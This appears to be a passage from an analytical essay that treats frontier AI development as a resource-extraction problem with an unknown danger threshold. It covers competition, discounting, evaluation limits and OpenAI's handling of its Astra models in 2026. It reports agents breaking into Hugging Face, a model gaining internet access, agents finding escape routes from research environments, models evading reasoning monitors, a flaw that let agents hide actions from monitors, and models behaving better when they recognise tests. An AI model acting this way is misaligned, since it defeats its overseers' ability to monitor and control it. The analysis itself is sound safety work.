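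Recent evidence is mixed. Astra refuses more forbidden requests than its predecessor, which raises the threshold for misuse. But Pachocki expects current methods of checking models' intentions to become less reliable. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its written reasoning in some tests. Both GPT-6.2 models were also easier to trick in early tests, and OpenAI then adjusted what they refuse.

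The lines in company policies, by contrast, move when people redraw them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wants limits on how far AI can surpass people but says they "can increase over time" (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). He ties the increases to confidence in safety measures and to growing human capabilities, which is reasonable if the true threshold rises too. But a company can also move a line because it is commercially inconvenient, even if the danger has not changed.

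### Rivals a few months behind

The town decides alone how much to pump, but an AI developer has competitors. Amodei said on 30 November that the leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. If the gap is three months, Anthropic's six-week delay gives up about half of that lead.

Developers of open-weight models, who publish the weights for anyone to download, also catch up within months. Suppose they take nine months to match a closed model released in September 2026. From June 2027, anyone could run an equally capable model without the closed developer's refusals or monitoring. The closed developer's safeguards are still useful, because they give defenders nine months to prepare. But a developer that stops at its present level can't keep the world at that level, so the equilibrium interval describes the developer's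 best choice only if rivals stop too.

A shared limit would address this. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* describes OpenAI's proposal to require safeguards before systems cross each of a series of thresholds. Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research on its successors, and Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments suggest that an agreed line should be easier to respect than an unknown one. But in their game, everyone suffered the loss if the group missed a known target. If a company slightly exceeds an agreed perplexity score, nothing happens unless the others punish it. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's text leaves open how to enforce the limits and that outsiders can't verify the company's scores. Pachocki hasn't proposed a first limit or a date, and Microsoft's head of AI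 says that different laboratories' scores aren't directly comparable, according to PYMNTS. With so few leading companies, the industry could still reach an agreement, especially if governments inspected the companies and could halt development, a power that Amodei wants the American government to have.

### Dangers that AI might reduce

Pumping a threatened aquifer supplies a town with water but risks contaminating the aquifer with salt, whereas AI might also lower the chance of other catastrophes. Altman, who has an interest in the claim, mentions treatments for disease and better defence against cyberattacks.

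Suppose that pandemics, wars and other dangers have a 0.5 per cent chance of ending everything each year, and that one more step in AI would permanently reduce this to 0.3 per cent. At a discount rate of 4 per cent, a constant benefit of 1 a year is worth 22.2 without the step and 23.3 with it. The step is worth taking for this reason alone if its own one-off risk of ending everything is below 4.4 per cent. At a discount rate of 1 per cent, the limit rises to 13 per cent. A lower discount rate widens the range over which the town should stay put, but here it justifies a larger risk, because the step makes the future safer and the future counts for more.

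The argument is much weaker if the new danger recurs. An AI hazard of only 0.2 per cent a year would cancel the whole gain. Developers might also get much of the protection without a general step, for example by giving defenders early access to their existing models. The argument supports a step only to the extent that the step itself reduces the other dangers.

### Testing a level before release

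An AI developer has one advantage over the town, which can't drain a copy of its aquifer to see what happens. The developer can put a new model in an isolated environment, ask it to do dangerous things and find out what it can do before anyone else uses it. Like a test well, this kind of test can locate a level of danger without causing a catastrophe.

A successful attack on a well-defended target proves that a model has the ability, but a failed one may only mean that the testers gave it poor tools. A test can also be too easy. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent on one hacking benchmark, which shows that its ability is at or above the top of the scale but not how far above. OpenAI also suspected that Astra's training data had included some of the material, so it built a new test from more recent vulnerabilities. In an outside evaluation, Astra left the 15 hardest challenges unsolved, which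 gives a rough upper limit on its ability as well as a lower one.

Tests of behaviour have a further problem, because a model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested. In a September 2025 study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, training designed to stop models from secretly breaking rules reduced one model's rate of covert rule-breaking in tests from 13 to 0.4 per cent. The model was o3. But models often recognised that they were being tested, and the researchers found that this awareness reduced covert behaviour. Part of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use.

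Suppose that one model in five would break its rules if it saw an advantage. A test catches 90 per cent of these models when they don't notice they are being tested, and none when they do. After a model passes, the chance that it is one of the rule-breakers is 2 per cent if such models never notice the test, 12 per cent if they notice half the time, and 19 per cent if they notice nine times out of ten. In the last case, passing the test lowers the chance only slightly from the original 20 per cent.

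The problem is growing, since GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did. Evidence from outside tests can help. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. According to Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo Research will place a team of six in the company for four months. The team will investigate whether training rewarded models for subverting their developers' intentions, and whether models have tried to do so in the company's own work. OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information from its reports, but may not ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable.

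### The case of GPT-6 Astra

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but what OpenAI learned from the incident shaped how it handled Astra.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI announces that it can't rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra and pauses internal work with it that doesn't meet stricter security rules |
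| 18 August | OpenAI reports a two-week pause in some training and keeps its largest planned run on hold |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts the large run |
| 1 September | OpenAI rates Astra as its first Critical model |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases Astra |
| 20 September | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models after a research model gains limited internet access |
| 1 October | OpenAI resumes training |
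| 18 November | OpenAI explains that it has held back GPT-6.1 Astra; GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, both rated Critical, are already on sale |

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it had reached its conclusion the night before, based on tests over the previous few days and expert opinions. On 18 August, it estimated that its new monitoring takes roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the work being monitored. Under the new rules, staff must pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. Outside experts estimated that the computing for the investigation of the July break-in cost between $4 million and $15 million, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

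By 1 September, OpenAI was confident enough in its safeguards to announce Astra's release in *Path to Astra* (2026). It limited access to the model's strongest hacking abilities and reported a new test based on the July break-in. In that test, GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to compromise surrounding systems in 56 per cent of trials, and Astra did so in none. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed the release two days later.

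The second pause lasted 11 days. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI used teams of agents to look for ways out of its research environments, and the agents found several, which OpenAI then closed. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI also built a central system that can stop research models within 35 seconds of an order. During the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of this kind. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a safety review before each new stage, from research to internal use to public release.

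The unknown-threshold formulation fits how OpenAI assessed Astra, because OpenAI had described the Critical level in advance, didn't know which model would reach it, and took precautions before it was sure. But it fits the surrounding events badly. None of the models in the July break-in had a Critical rating, so the levels below Critical weren't safe, and no catastrophe followed when Astra reached Critical. The pauses also make little sense if the threshold is fixed, since OpenAI resumed training each time with the same aim of building stronger models.

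The hazard-rate formulation fits better, provided safeguards can lower the hazard, as OpenAI tried to do by isolating and monitoring its models. Gan's model describes this well because, in it, safety knowledge lowers both the state hazard and the step hazard.

Unauthorised activity may be discovered only after a delay. Since July, OpenAI has reviewed its models' past activity and told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Some earlier weeks had therefore only looked quiet, which is the situation Liski and Salanié's planner faces. Outsiders also found weaknesses that the company had missed. In October, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, reported a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitors. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had repaired the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they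 had not verified the repairs.

OpenAI's policy limited the control (the pace of training and release) but hardly limited the stock (the capability of its models). It slowed some training, held back one model and said that the September pause hurt its competitive position, but by 18 November it had released GPT-6.2 Astra, which is stronger than the model that caused the alarm in August. It is hard to judge from incidents alone whether the pauses made the stronger model safe enough. There were two escapes in the three months from July to September. Even if that rate hadn't changed, there would be about a 26 per cent chance of two months without an escape.
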